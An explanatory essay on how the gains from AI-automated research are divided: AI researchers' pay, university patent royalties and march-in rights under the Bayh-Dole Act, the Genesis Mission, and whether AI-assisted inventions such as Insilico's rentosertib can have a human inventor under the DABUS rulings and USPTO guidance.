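The pay of AI scientists shows how much a scarce skill can earn while companies compete for it. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. In 2001, the threshold for the top 1 percent of earners was $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in universities. By 2021, it was $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, all in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two grew about fivefold, compared with a 75 percent increase among scientists in general.

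Those figures compare different people, and industry may attract researchers who would have earned more anywhere. Akcigit and colleagues therefore also compared researchers who left a university for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Those who went to industry earned 63 percent more as a result. They also published 64 percent fewer papers three years later, so some of the extra pay may compensate them for giving up open research. However, the records leave out unexercised share options and capital gains, which can be a large part of what a technology company's staff receive. An employee who holds shares gains as an owner even if automation reduces their wages.

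This is good evidence that technical progress can raise scientists' pay, but weak evidence that automated research will. The data end in 2021, before AI agents could do much of these scientists' work. They were building a technology that companies badly wanted and few people knew how to build. A chemist whose work AI can do is in a different position, and so are AI researchers now that agents complete a growing share of their tasks.

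*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) has more recent figures, from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI systems. On average, they earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main job. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for the hardest tasks and rarest qualifications, and close to zero for routine tasks. These figures come from one platform and cover hourly pay for side work, which may not last. But they suggest that the premium is for scarce expertise rather than expertise in general, since professionals in the same field get very different amounts depending on how many others could do the task.

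The same reasoning favours people with rare experimental skills. If AI proposes ten times as many drug candidates, somebody has to test them, and a biologist who can keep a difficult cell culture alive becomes more valuable. Even OpenAI's robotic protein experiment needed people in the laboratory. This prediction is based on scarcity and lacks the kind of pay data available for AI scientists. How long any pay premium lasted would depend on how quickly other people could learn the skill and how soon robots could take over the work. It would also depend on whether laboratories had the money and equipment to test the extra candidates, because skilled experimenters are not in a strong position to ask for higher pay if laboratories can't run more tests.

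## What universities, their inventors and public funders receive

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 requires American universities, unlike companies, to give their inventors a share of patent income whenever a federal grant paid for the research. Under the act, the university usually gets the patent, and the government can use the invention for free but receives no money.

### How the Act divides an invention

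Before 1980 the government usually kept the patents on research it paid for. It held about 28,000 and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them (Chan and Tierney, 2026, *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal*). Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act still use those numbers to argue that inventions go to waste in government hands. The numbers are weaker evidence than they look because, as the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996, many of the patents came from defence contracts, and the contractors could have kept them but hadn't wanted to.

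The Act covers "subject inventions", which are inventions that belong to the funding recipient and were either conceived or first made to work during research under a federal funding agreement. A chemist who thinks of a compound on holiday and first synthesises it with grant money has made a subject invention.

The researcher has to report the invention to the university, which then has two months to report it to the agency that paid. Without these reports, the government's later rights are hard to use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found patents that don't mention federal support or that identify the wrong grant (*Intellectual Property*, 2026). In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Act's regulations, published a sample reporting form after GAO recommended one in a draft report.

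The university then has two years to decide whether to keep title. If it declines, the agency can take the rights or let the inventor have them. For three decades many universities assumed that a federal grant automatically gave them ownership, until the US Supreme Court ruled otherwise in *Stanford v. Roche* in 2011.

Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, signed a form agreeing to assign future inventions to the university. Stanford then sent him to Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a new method of copying DNA. There he signed a visitor's form saying that he did "hereby assign" any inventions to Cetus. While at Cetus, Holodniy worked out a way to measure HIV in blood, which Stanford later tested and patented with help from federal money. Roche bought Cetus's DNA-copying business and sold HIV tests, and Stanford sued Roche. An appeals court held that the Cetus form had transferred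 Holodniy's rights immediately, whereas he had only promised Stanford that he would transfer them in the future.

Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act had given it the invention anyway. The Supreme Court disagreed 7–2, holding that an invention belongs first to the inventor and that a university can "retain" only what the inventor has transferred to it. Universities rewrote their forms, and since 2018 the regulations have required grant recipients to get written assignments from their research staff.

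A university that holds title to an invention looks for a company to license it to. The Act favours small firms, and a company that gets exclusive US rights must agree to manufacture the product substantially in the United States unless the agency waives the rule.

The Bayh-Dole Act requires universities to share royalties with inventors but doesn't specify a percentage. Whatever remains after expenses must support research or education, as the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), a group that campaigns for the Act, emphasises. Stanford's long-standing formula gives 15 percent of royalties to its licensing office, subtracts the patent costs, and splits the rest equally between the inventors, their department and their school. If a sensor earns $1 million in royalties and its patent cost $50,000, the office receives $150,000, and $800,000 is left after the patent costs. The inventors together, the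 department and the school each get about $267,000, so two inventors would receive about $133,000 each.

Other universities split the money differently, and some revise their formulas. WARF, the foundation that licenses patents for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced a new formula on July 1, 2026, that changed how the university's share supports laboratories, departments and schools.

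The government keeps a free, permanent licence that covers use by or for the United States. The Army could hire a manufacturer to make the patented sensor for its soldiers without paying Stanford. But the licence brings in no income, because the government can't transfer it and has no right to royalties.

The last step is march-in, the power to make the patent holder license somebody else. An agency can use it on any of four grounds:

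- the patent holder isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use
- a health or safety need is going unmet
- the patent holder isn't meeting federal requirements for public use
- a company has broken the manufacturing rule, or never agreed to it

If the patent holder refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself.

### What the licences earn

American universities made $3.6 billion from patents in 2023 and about $2.7 billion in 2024, according to ITIF's *Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits, but Great Harms*. The federal government paid for $64.7 billion of university research in 2024, so universities made about four cents from patents for each federal research dollar that year. The ratio is only a rough guide, since today's royalties come from research done many years ago and some of that research had other funders.

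A handful of licences bring in much of the money. Only four of the 605 licences earning royalties for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made more than $1 million, according to a 2023 MIT study cited by ITIF. The $520 million that UCLA initially received for its share of the Xtandi royalty is nearly a fifth of what all American universities earned from licensing in 2024. One such sale can change the national total by more than the annual income from ordinary licences at dozens of universities, so the 23 percent fall from 2023 to 2024 may not mean much.

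The number of deals is steadier but has also been falling. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) counts 7,813 new licences in 2024, down from a peak of 8,688 in 2021. Universities also granted 1,538 options, which let a company reserve a licence for later, down from 1,743 in 2021. The number of new companies built on university technology fell from 1,119 in 2020 to 962 in 2024. AI tools for research improved greatly over those years but have not yet led to more licensing. They may eventually, since it takes a long time to turn a result into a patent and a patent into a deal.

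Norway provides the best evidence on whether it matters how the university and the inventor split the money. Until 2003 Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright, an arrangement known as the professor's privilege. Norway then moved ownership to the universities and left researchers with about a third of the income, which is close to the American arrangement. Using records on Norwegian workers, firms and patents, Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, found that the rate at which university researchers started companies and their rate of patenting both fell by about 50 percent after the change. The quality of the start-ups and patents also declined.

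Hvide and Jones compared the researchers with people outside the universities, whom the reform didn't affect, so a general slump can't explain the drop. But they studied only one reform in one small country, and that reform took two thirds of the income from researchers who had been getting all of it. An American professor who already receives a third might react less strongly to a smaller cut.

The Norwegian result might also weaken if AI did most of the inventing. A commercial invention needs effort from the researcher and support from the university, and cutting the researcher's share discourages that effort. An AI system doesn't need a royalty to keep working. But starting a company takes a person years of work however the idea arose, and start-ups in Norway fell as steeply as patents did.

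### Why march-in rights bring in no money

No federal agency has ever used its march-in rights. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to use them since 1980, mostly about the prices of drugs and other medical products, and have turned them all down, according to GAO. As a result, no court has interpreted the four grounds for using them.

The main dispute is over price. The Act defines bringing an invention into use as making its benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". Campaigners say a price that patients can't afford fails this test. In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price when deciding whether an invention was available on reasonable terms and whether a health need was going unmet. The draft received 51,762 comments, about 91 percent of them in favour, but every university that commented opposed it. As of December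 2025, NIST had no date for finishing the guidance, because the agencies couldn't agree on it.

The guidance might not have changed much even if it had been finished. It would have been voluntary, and most drugs have patents that didn't come from federal grants. Those patents could still block a rival after an agency had marched in on the rest. The threat of march-in may still have some value, since several people GAO interviewed thought it encourages companies to develop what they license.

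March-in would also earn no royalty for the agency that paid for the research. It lets a second company make the product, which should lower the price, but the savings would go to patients and insurers, including federal programmes such as Medicare.

From 1989 to 1995, the NIH instead required "reasonable pricing" for drugs that came out of its research agreements and licences. *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act and the Folly of Price Controls* blames the rule for a collapse in those research agreements. That is plausible, because a company choosing between two research partners will prefer the one that doesn't limit its price. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in the drug industry over those six years.

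### The proposal to take half

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research. Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025) put the potential gain at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Lutnick said the money would pay for Social Security, the federal pension system, according to Zhang's *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (2025).

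Half of all patent income in 2024 was $1.35 billion. Social Security spent $4.11 billion a day, so that amount would pay for about eight hours of its spending.

ITIF also replies that companies in university research parks already generate $33 billion a year in federal tax, over 20 times what Lutnick's plan would raise. That is a bad comparison, since many of those companies would exist and pay tax elsewhere without the parks. IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* more modestly estimates that university licensing generates over $6 billion a year in federal tax, while half the royalties in 2023 would have come to at most $1.8 billion.

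Even so, the government could collect both the $1.8 billion and the $6 billion, and it would lose money only if the plan discouraged enough licensing. If royalties and tax revenue fell by the same percentage, the government would break even at a fall of about 23 percent, when half of the remaining royalties and the lost tax would each be $1.4 billion. Norway's experience suggests that a fall that large is possible, but its reform took the money from inventors, while Lutnick's plan would take it from universities unless they passed the cut on to inventors.

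A broader calculation supports the tax argument better. The National Science Board cites an estimate by Jones and Summers that each dollar of research produces $5 to $10 in benefits across the economy. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national income, so if those benefits are taxable, the government gets back between 85 cents and $1.70. Half of university patent income comes to two cents per federal research dollar. The $5 to $10 estimate is an average for all research and may be wrong for university science, but it would have to be too high by a factor of forty for royalties to be the better source.

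The Senate passed a version of the Bayh-Dole Act with a repayment rule, but the final law left it out. Opponents of Lutnick's plan give slightly different reasons for this. ITIF says the agencies expected too little revenue to justify the paperwork, while the Bayh-Dole Coalition says the agencies feared the rule would discourage companies from licensing.

Chan and Tierney, two patent lawyers, think a well-designed share could work. They suggest that agencies write it into new grants, that Congress pass a narrow law, that agencies attach it to march-in rights, or that universities opt in. In return, the government would help pay for patent lawsuits and protect university patents abroad. They prefer the opt-in version because it could start immediately. But it would attract the universities that expect the most from government help and the least from their royalties, so it might raise very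 little. Chan and Tierney concede that royalties often barely cover the cost of patenting and running a licensing office.

A share of company profits would raise more than a share of royalties. Thomas Woodson proposes a profit share in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, a summer 2026 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. A company would pay nothing until it had recovered its costs, then perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its net profit until it had repaid some multiple of the original public investment. If its revenue passed a threshold such as $500 million a year, it would pay about 20 percent of its profit until the patents expired.

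For the drug Xtandi, a share of profits could have been worth much more than a share of royalties. Half of the University of California's $33.3 million royalty in 2015 would have been about $17 million. If, for illustration, the companies selling the drug had made a profit of 30 percent on $1.9 billion of sales, a fifth of that profit would have been $114 million. The drawback of sharing profits is that companies can move them between products and countries much more easily than they can hide sales.

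In *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), the economist Dean Baker rejects profit-sharing because it would leave drug patents in place. Baker argues that patent monopolies encourage companies to misrepresent how safe and effective their drugs are, and that they distort the direction of research. Under Baker's plan, the government would pay for development and clinical trials as well, and any manufacturer could sell the approved drug cheaply from the first day. Baker expects public health programmes to save close to 90 percent on those drugs and to recover the cost quickly. But the government would also pay for all the drugs that fail in trials.

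### What the administration did next

The Commerce Department began acting on Lutnick's idea without waiting for Congress. Soon after the interview, NIST invited applications for research funding on terms that let it demand royalties or a share of revenue. A month earlier, Lutnick had written to Harvard threatening to use march-in rights on its patents, saying it had reported inventions late, neglected American manufacturers and failed to put inventions to use. This would be an unusual first use of march-in, because nobody was complaining about a price. In February 2026, GAO still described the power as never used.

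In January 2026, IPWatchdog, which opposes the plan, reported that Lutnick was urging the White House to put it into an executive order. That summer, Woodson still described it as a suggestion. In October, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) attacked a newer idea, that the government should manage its research spending like a venture capital fund.

The White House science office has a different complaint from Lutnick's. *Science*, its July report to the president (Kratsios 2026), says that the country paid for discoveries "but did not ensure that the benefits accrued to our nation". Its examples are flat-panel displays and batteries, which Americans invented and Asian factories produced, and a royalty wouldn't have brought that manufacturing back to the United States.

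In the report, Kratsios recommends more portable fellowships for graduate students, which could reduce the government's claim to inventions. The Bayh-Dole Act bars agencies from claiming any rights in inventions made on fellowships whose main purpose is education. If money moved from project grants to such fellowships, the government would have no licence to the resulting inventions and no march-in rights.

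### When an AI system makes the invention

The Bayh-Dole Act defines an invention as something that is or may be patentable. US patent law requires a human inventor, so a result that no person conceived probably can't be a "subject invention" covered by the Act. The university would have no patent to license and no duty to report the result, and the government would not receive a free licence or march-in rights. This conclusion is based on the text of the statute, not on a court ruling.

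| Case | Subject invention? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A professor with a federal grant uses AI but forms the complete idea | Yes | The professor conceived it in funded research |
| A professor forms the idea with AI before the grant, then first makes it work with grant money | Yes | Making it work in funded research is enough |
| A company's scientist forms the idea with AI, and a university tests it with grant money | Usually no | The invention belongs to the company, which received no grant |
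| An AI system forms the idea and tests it with grant money, and no person conceived it | Probably no | It is probably unpatentable |

The case of the company's scientist could become common, because AI can propose far more drug candidates than anyone can test and a company may want a university to do the testing. If a federal grant covers the work, the public pays for the testing but gets no rights in the compound. The university could ask for a share of the patent in return, and it would have a strong bargaining position if few other laboratories could run the test.

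The government keeps some rights even when nothing is patentable. Federal grant rules let it use a project's data and authorize others to do so. It also has a licence to use copyrighted work from the project, such as papers. That licence is separate from the Bayh-Dole Act, as the title of TagTeam's *Why Bayh-Dole has nothing to do with public access to articles* (2026) makes clear. If an AI system found a new alloy on its own, the government might be able to claim only the experimental records, but those might be enough for a competitor to make the alloy.

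If a grant pays for a laboratory's access to a commercial AI model, and a researcher conceives an invention while using the model on the funded project, the invention is a subject invention, because the Act covers research that the government funds "in whole or in part". The government's claim is against the university. The AI company has only sold a service, so the grant gives it no duties and no share, although its terms of sale might give it either.

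The position changes if the university pays an AI company to carry out the research, because the Act also applies to subcontracts for research work. An AI company that took a goal from the university, ran the experiments and delivered the answer could count as a research subcontractor. Under the standard grant clause, a subcontractor keeps the rights to its own inventions, and the university cannot demand them as a condition of the subcontract. The AI company might then own the inventions, even if its service today hands every result to the customer. Someone at the company would still have to qualify as the inventor, which would be hard to show if its staff never saw the problem.

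The government has a much weaker claim to an invention when public money only helped to build the model used to make it. The regulations give the example of an instrument that a laboratory buys with federal funds and later uses on privately funded research, at no cost to the federal project. An invention from the private project is not a subject invention. By the same reasoning, a federal agency that paid to train a chemistry model might have no rights in a drug that a company later designed with it, unless the agency had written those rights into the model's licence.

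Automation could also leave some inventors with larger shares for less work. In Germany, an employee's payment shrinks as the employer's resources contribute more to the invention, but Stanford's formula makes no such adjustment. Anyone who counts as an inventor shares in a third of the net income, whether they spent ten years on the idea or an afternoon refining an AI system's suggestion. If AI replaced three of the four people who would have split that third, the remaining inventor would receive all of it. If nobody qualified as an inventor, nobody would receive the inventors' share. Universities would have good reason to rewrite the formula, though their staff could reasonably object.

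More inventions would not necessarily make universities richer. If a university patents 100 inventions a year at $20,000 each and AI raises the number to 1,000, its annual patent bill rises from $2 million to $20 million long before any royalties arrive. Unless companies want ten times as many licences, most of the extra patents will earn nothing. The university would do better to use AI to choose which inventions to patent, since four good choices out of 605 can matter more than the other 601.

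A larger change may come from research done without a grant. Kratsios puts American companies' research spending at around $700 billion a year, more than three times that of government and higher education combined. The Bayh-Dole Act doesn't cover discoveries that an AI company makes on its own computers with its own money. If automated research grows fastest in this privately funded work, the government will have rights in a smaller share of discoveries, even if Congress strengthens the Act.

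### Who owns results from the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's main programme for automating science. President Trump started it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), that told the Department of Energy to build a platform combining federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The department counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, Department of Energy, 2026).

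The order leaves the question of who owns the results to the energy secretary, who must set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, "including innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". It sets no deadline for these policies, though several of its other tasks have deadlines of 60 to 270 days. Partnerships must also "maximize public benefit", but the order doesn't define that phrase. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a taxpayer couldn't use the phrase to sue for a share.

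Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*). Who owns the results depends on the terms of each agreement rather than the size of the contribution, and the order allows several kinds of agreement with very different outcomes.

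Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a company provides resources for joint work with a federal laboratory and gets the option of an exclusive licence to new technology from the project, as the National Science Board explains. If computing credits counted as the company's contribution, an AI company could obtain exclusive rights to a material that a national laboratory discovered. The government would normally keep its own free licence, but other manufacturers would be excluded.

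Another is a user agreement, which lets outsiders book time on federal equipment. Under the Energy Department's usual terms, a company that pays the full cost can keep its data private and own its inventions. The order also permits "other appropriate arrangements". These could include what the government calls "other transaction agreements", which Woodson notes fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act. An agency using one could negotiate a royalty for the public or give up even the government's free licence.

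Any money that moved from university grants into these negotiated partnerships would lose the Act's standard terms unless the negotiators put them back. Darío Gil, who leads the Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Where the Act does apply, it already contains a small version of the repayment Lutnick wants. Universities and other nonprofit organisations run many of the national laboratories for the government. If such a laboratory's net royalty income in a year exceeds 5 percent of its budget, part of the excess goes to the US Treasury. A laboratory with a $1 billion budget would owe money only if it earned more than $50 million in net royalties that year. Few discoveries have earned that much, but a laboratory that ran AI agents and robots through the night for several years might make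 one that does.

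## Who can hold a patent on an invention made with AI

A national laboratory that runs AI agents can collect patent royalties on what they find only if a person counts as the inventor. An invention belongs first to its inventor, as *Stanford v. Roche* confirmed, so an employer, university or investor that later holds the patent has to trace its claim back to that person, usually through an assignment. Lawyers call this the chain of title. UCLA, for example, owned the patent on Xtandi because the chemists who invented the compound had transferred their rights. If no human invented something, there is no first owner to transfer the rights.

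### The DABUS rulings

The AI developer Stephen Thaler tried to change this rule. Starting in 2018, he applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor.

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). It held that an inventor must be a human being, because the US patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual". The court did not decide when a person who invents with AI's help can get a patent.

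The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). In Britain the inventor is the "actual deviser" of the invention, and only the inventor, or someone whose right comes from the inventor, can receive a patent. Thaler claimed the right because he owned DABUS, just as the owner of a cow owns her calf. The court held that this rule applies only to physical property. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court rules that an AI machine is not an inventor*, owning a machine does not give the owner a right to patents on what it creates.

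These rulings did not settle the more common question of how much a person must contribute when AI does part of the work. The British judges took at face value Thaler's statement that DABUS had invented the container alone, according to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023). They therefore did not have to consider that question. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, also set aside the broader question of whether machine-made advances should be patentable, in a passage quoted in NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023).

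The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor, but it checks only that the applicant has named one, not whether that person is the true inventor (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026, *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*). When its appeal board rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor in 2021, it added that it knew of no rule preventing the user or owner of such a system from naming themselves as the inventor. National courts settle any dispute about who the inventor was. Germany's highest civil court showed in its own DABUS ruling that it expects applicants can always find a person to name.

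Japanese courts ruled against Thaler in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025. Shchetynin and colleagues report that Japan's patent office identifies inventors from the whole description and drawings, whereas inventorship under US law depends only on the claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. China also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Its rules define an inventor as a person who makes a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features, and exclude anyone who only organised the work or provided the equipment, so a company that only paid for the AI system would not qualify.

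South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its office registers applications without examining whether the inventions qualify. The patent is also of little use abroad. An applicant who files in one country normally has a year to file in others and keep the original filing date, but the US office will not honor that date if the first filing names an AI system as the only inventor.

The countries differ more in who can challenge a granted patent for naming the wrong inventors. In the United States, a competitor sued for infringement can argue that the patent is invalid on that ground. In Britain and Germany, generally only someone who claims a better right to the invention can do so. If AI did the inventing, there may be no such person, so a patent with doubtful inventorship is probably safer there than in the United States.

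### The American test for AI-assisted inventions

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) set out its current position in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). It treats AI systems as tools that people use, like laboratory equipment and databases. An examiner presumes that the people named as inventors on an application are the true inventors, and rejects the claims if the application lists an AI system as an inventor.

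The test for inventorship is conception, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. The idea must be a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive further research.

When several people work on an invention, American courts decide who is a joint inventor using three conditions from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must be significant compared with the invention as a whole, and the person must do more than explain what the field already knows. Under the 2025 guidance, these conditions apply only between people, so they don't apply to a person working alone with AI.

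The office's February 2024 guidance, which the 2025 guidance withdrew in full, applied the Pannu conditions to a person working alone with AI. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach*. The office also gave examples and rules of thumb. Stating a problem to an AI system or recognising that its answer was good did not make someone an inventor. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might, as might building or training a system to solve a specific problem.

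The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) compare the change to telling referees to enforce the same rules with a different emphasis. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, but the new one encourages examiners to grant more patents.

Yet the 2025 test is stricter on paper in one respect. Suppose a battery fluid needs a new salt and a new solvent, and a chemist devises the salt while an AI system proposes the solvent. Under the 2024 test, the salt would probably have counted as a significant contribution, which was enough to make the chemist an inventor. The 2025 test requires the chemist to have conceived the complete invention, including the solvent. If a human colleague had proposed the solvent, the two would have been joint inventors.

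The office avoids this result by treating the solvent as help to the chemist. It cites an 1853 ruling that Samuel Morse was still the inventor of the telegraph even though he had learned from books and consulted experts. But none of those books or experts had described Morse's telegraph. If an expert had given him the finished design, the expert would have been the inventor. An AI system may supply a finished design, and the guidance doesn't explain why the user should then count as the person who conceived it.

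### A chemist, a manager and an automatic laboratory

A chemist who wants to block a protein might choose where on it a drug should bind, set limits on the molecule's size and toxicity, and run a generative model that returns 500 structures. The chemist then picks twelve, makes them, changes a side group on the best one and files for a patent.

Under US law, a person must have the idea of a chemical compound's structure and a working method of making it to have conceived the compound (Bloomberg Government, *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?*, 2026). The chemist had both by the time of filing. The altered side group helps the chemist's claim to be the inventor because the model's output did not include the final structure.

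Without that change, the result would depend on which earlier case a court followed. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a researcher who first confirmed that a compound worked was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived the active compound beforehand, and the researcher who picked it out from several candidates was the inventor. If an AI system cannot conceive anything in the legal sense, the chemist's position is closer to that of the second researcher. This is probably the best argument for the office's approach, though no court has yet tested it in a case involving AI.

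Suppose a manager asks an AI system to "find a drug that slows scarring of the lungs" and receives a formula. American courts have long held that asking for a result without specifying what it is or how to achieve it is not inventing. Reading the formula afterwards probably doesn't make the manager an inventor either. The 2025 guidance dropped the statement that appreciating an AI system's output is not enough, so the manager may get past an examiner more easily than before, but the court decisions behind that statement still stand.

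The company might still obtain a patent by naming somebody else as the inventor. If the AI system supplied only the molecule's structure and a chemist had to devise a way of making it, the chemist might qualify. Bloomberg Government's contributors think the person who operated the generative model might too. If the system also supplied a workable method of making the molecule, there might be no one the company could name.

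*When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing*, by the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, describes a laboratory in which an AI system proposes experiments, robots run them, and the system uses the results to plan the next round. The system finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times as active. The only human involved pressed "start" and read the answer. The firm concludes that there may be no inventor and no patent, because nobody conceived the mutation. If the application named the person who pressed "start" as the inventor, it would still lack a real inventor and would also contain a false statement.

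The firm recommends that scientists write down the problem, their design choices and their expectations before they use AI. It also suggests that companies could refuse to seek a patent until a scientist has completed a set number of rounds with the system, perhaps five or ten. Repeated rounds may show judgement, but a scientist who only asked for something better ten times would not have conceived the invention.

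Lawyers also disagree about how much to record. Rich and Borella advise keeping the full history of prompts and responses as evidence of human control. Sterne Kessler warns that an opponent could use a detailed log against the inventor, and prefers a policy of keeping only part of the history. A log would help if it showed the chemist rejecting bad structures, but not if it showed the manager copying the first answer.

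### Insilico's lung drug

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find both the target and the structure of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The drug has entered Phase III, the last stage of trials before a company seeks approval. In a press release, Insilico credited the discovery to its AI platform. The company's patent on the chemical structure names five people as inventors, including the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, and does not mention AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026), a French summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

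The law firm Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* uses the company's publications to separate the human work from the AI's. A system called PandaOmics searched for proteins involved in scarring and ranked TNIK first. A second system, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel to design molecules that would block TNIK. The scientists chose the pocket on TNIK where the molecule should bind, added a chemical constraint to narrow the results, and evaluated and refined the output over several rounds. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* reports that the company made and tested fewer than 80 compounds before it had a lead molecule.

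Insilico's scientists therefore look much more like the chemist than the manager. The company's general counsel, Joanna Wang, writes that choosing among the candidates took significant human expertise, and describes a process for recording each inventor's contribution. But a challenger could quote the company's own public claims that AI designed the structure. A company has good commercial reasons to credit the AI when talking to investors, even though it has good legal reasons to credit people when applying for a patent. Both accounts can be true only if selecting and refining a structure counts as conceiving it.

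The defence may also differ between patents. Insilico has one US patent on a family of compounds that includes rentosertib and another on methods of using such compounds to inhibit a protein. Courts assess inventorship claim by claim, so a person who conceived a use for a molecule, but not the molecule itself, might qualify as an inventor only of the use.

Sarah Korman, the top lawyer at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, assumes that an invention needs a human inventor. LegalTech Monitor's *AI at the Speed of Enterprise R&D* (2025) reports that Korman knew of no agent that could yet generate drugs "without any type of human interaction". Rentosertib did involve human interaction, but that is a much lower standard than conception, and the manager also interacted with the system.

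### How a granted patent could fail

US law usually lets a patent holder correct a mistaken list of inventors. But in April 2026, the Federal Circuit held in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and cannot be corrected. The owner in that case had left out an inventor and could not find them. Steptoe points out that an owner would be in a worse position if a court decided that AI had conceived a molecule, because the law forbids listing AI as an inventor and there would be no person to add instead.

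Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who represented Thaler, warns that more patents will face this risk as AI does more of the work. The USPTO answers that an AI system is no more a missing inventor than a calculator is. That addresses the objection that the list of inventors omits the AI, but not the objection that the people listed never conceived the whole invention. The office's guidance also doesn't bind judges.

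The risk is hard to quantify because there are no rulings yet. US courts also set a high standard for invalidating a patent, requiring "clear and convincing" evidence. Challengers often lack such evidence because applicants in most countries don't have to disclose how they made an invention. Shchetynin and colleagues add that patent law relies on inventors who were left off a patent to complain, which an AI system cannot do. A false list of human inventors may therefore stand for years, until a lawsuit forces the company to hand over its laboratory records.

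Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should treat doubt about inventorship as a risk of its own and lower the price to reflect it. A simple version of the discount is:

discount = p × (V − W)

V is the drug's value with a valid patent, W is its value without it, and p is the chance that a court invalidates the patent. If V is $1 billion, W is $300 million and p is 10 percent, the buyer should pay $70 million less. W is above zero because a drug can have other patents, and US regulators generally don't let companies that make copies rely on a new drug's test data for about five years.

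A buyer who estimated p from the share of all patents that are invalidated would set it too low, because competitors seldom spend money challenging the patent on a failed drug. If one AI-designed drug in five succeeded, and 2 percent of patents on AI-designed drugs were invalidated, all of them on successful drugs, the risk for a successful drug would be 10 percent. Buying many such drugs would not spread the risk much, since a single appeal court ruling on conception could weaken all their patents at once.

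Buyers can reduce p by inspecting the records before they pay. Bloomberg Government's contributors advise them to check whether a company can show human conception or is relying on undocumented AI output. A buyer can also hold back part of the price or require the seller to cover a loss. So far, the doubt does not seem to have deterred many buyers. Insilico Medicine (2026) put the potential value of its agreements that year at about $10 billion. Potential value normally includes payments that depend on later success, so buyers had not committed all of that money.

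### Proposals for deciding who gets title

One proposal is to give ownership of the patent to the person who used the AI system. The user knows what problem needs solving and is often the one who will test the answer. American practice already comes close to this, because patent examiners presume that the person named as inventor on the application is the inventor. But a user who wrote only a one-sentence prompt would receive up to 20 years of exclusive rights. If five companies put the same question to similar models in the same week, the first to file could stop the other four from using the invention.

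Thaler wanted the owner of an AI system to own the patents on its inventions. That rule was simple to apply to DABUS because Thaler had built, owned and operated it. But most researchers rent access to a model that belongs to an AI company. Under Thaler's rule, the AI company could own the patent on a drug that a customer found with its model, even if nobody at the company knew about the disease the drug treats.

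Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (August 2026) proposes that Congress let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. Congress would replace "individual" in the statute with "inventive entity" and abolish the inventor's oath. Applicants would then no longer risk listing the wrong inventors or be tempted to exaggerate a scientist's role. However, the proposal assumes that somebody already owns the invention. Ownership now begins with the inventor, so Congress would also have to decide who first owns an invention that has no inventor. A contract could settle that between a customer and an AI company, but it wouldn't bind an outsider who reached the same result independently.

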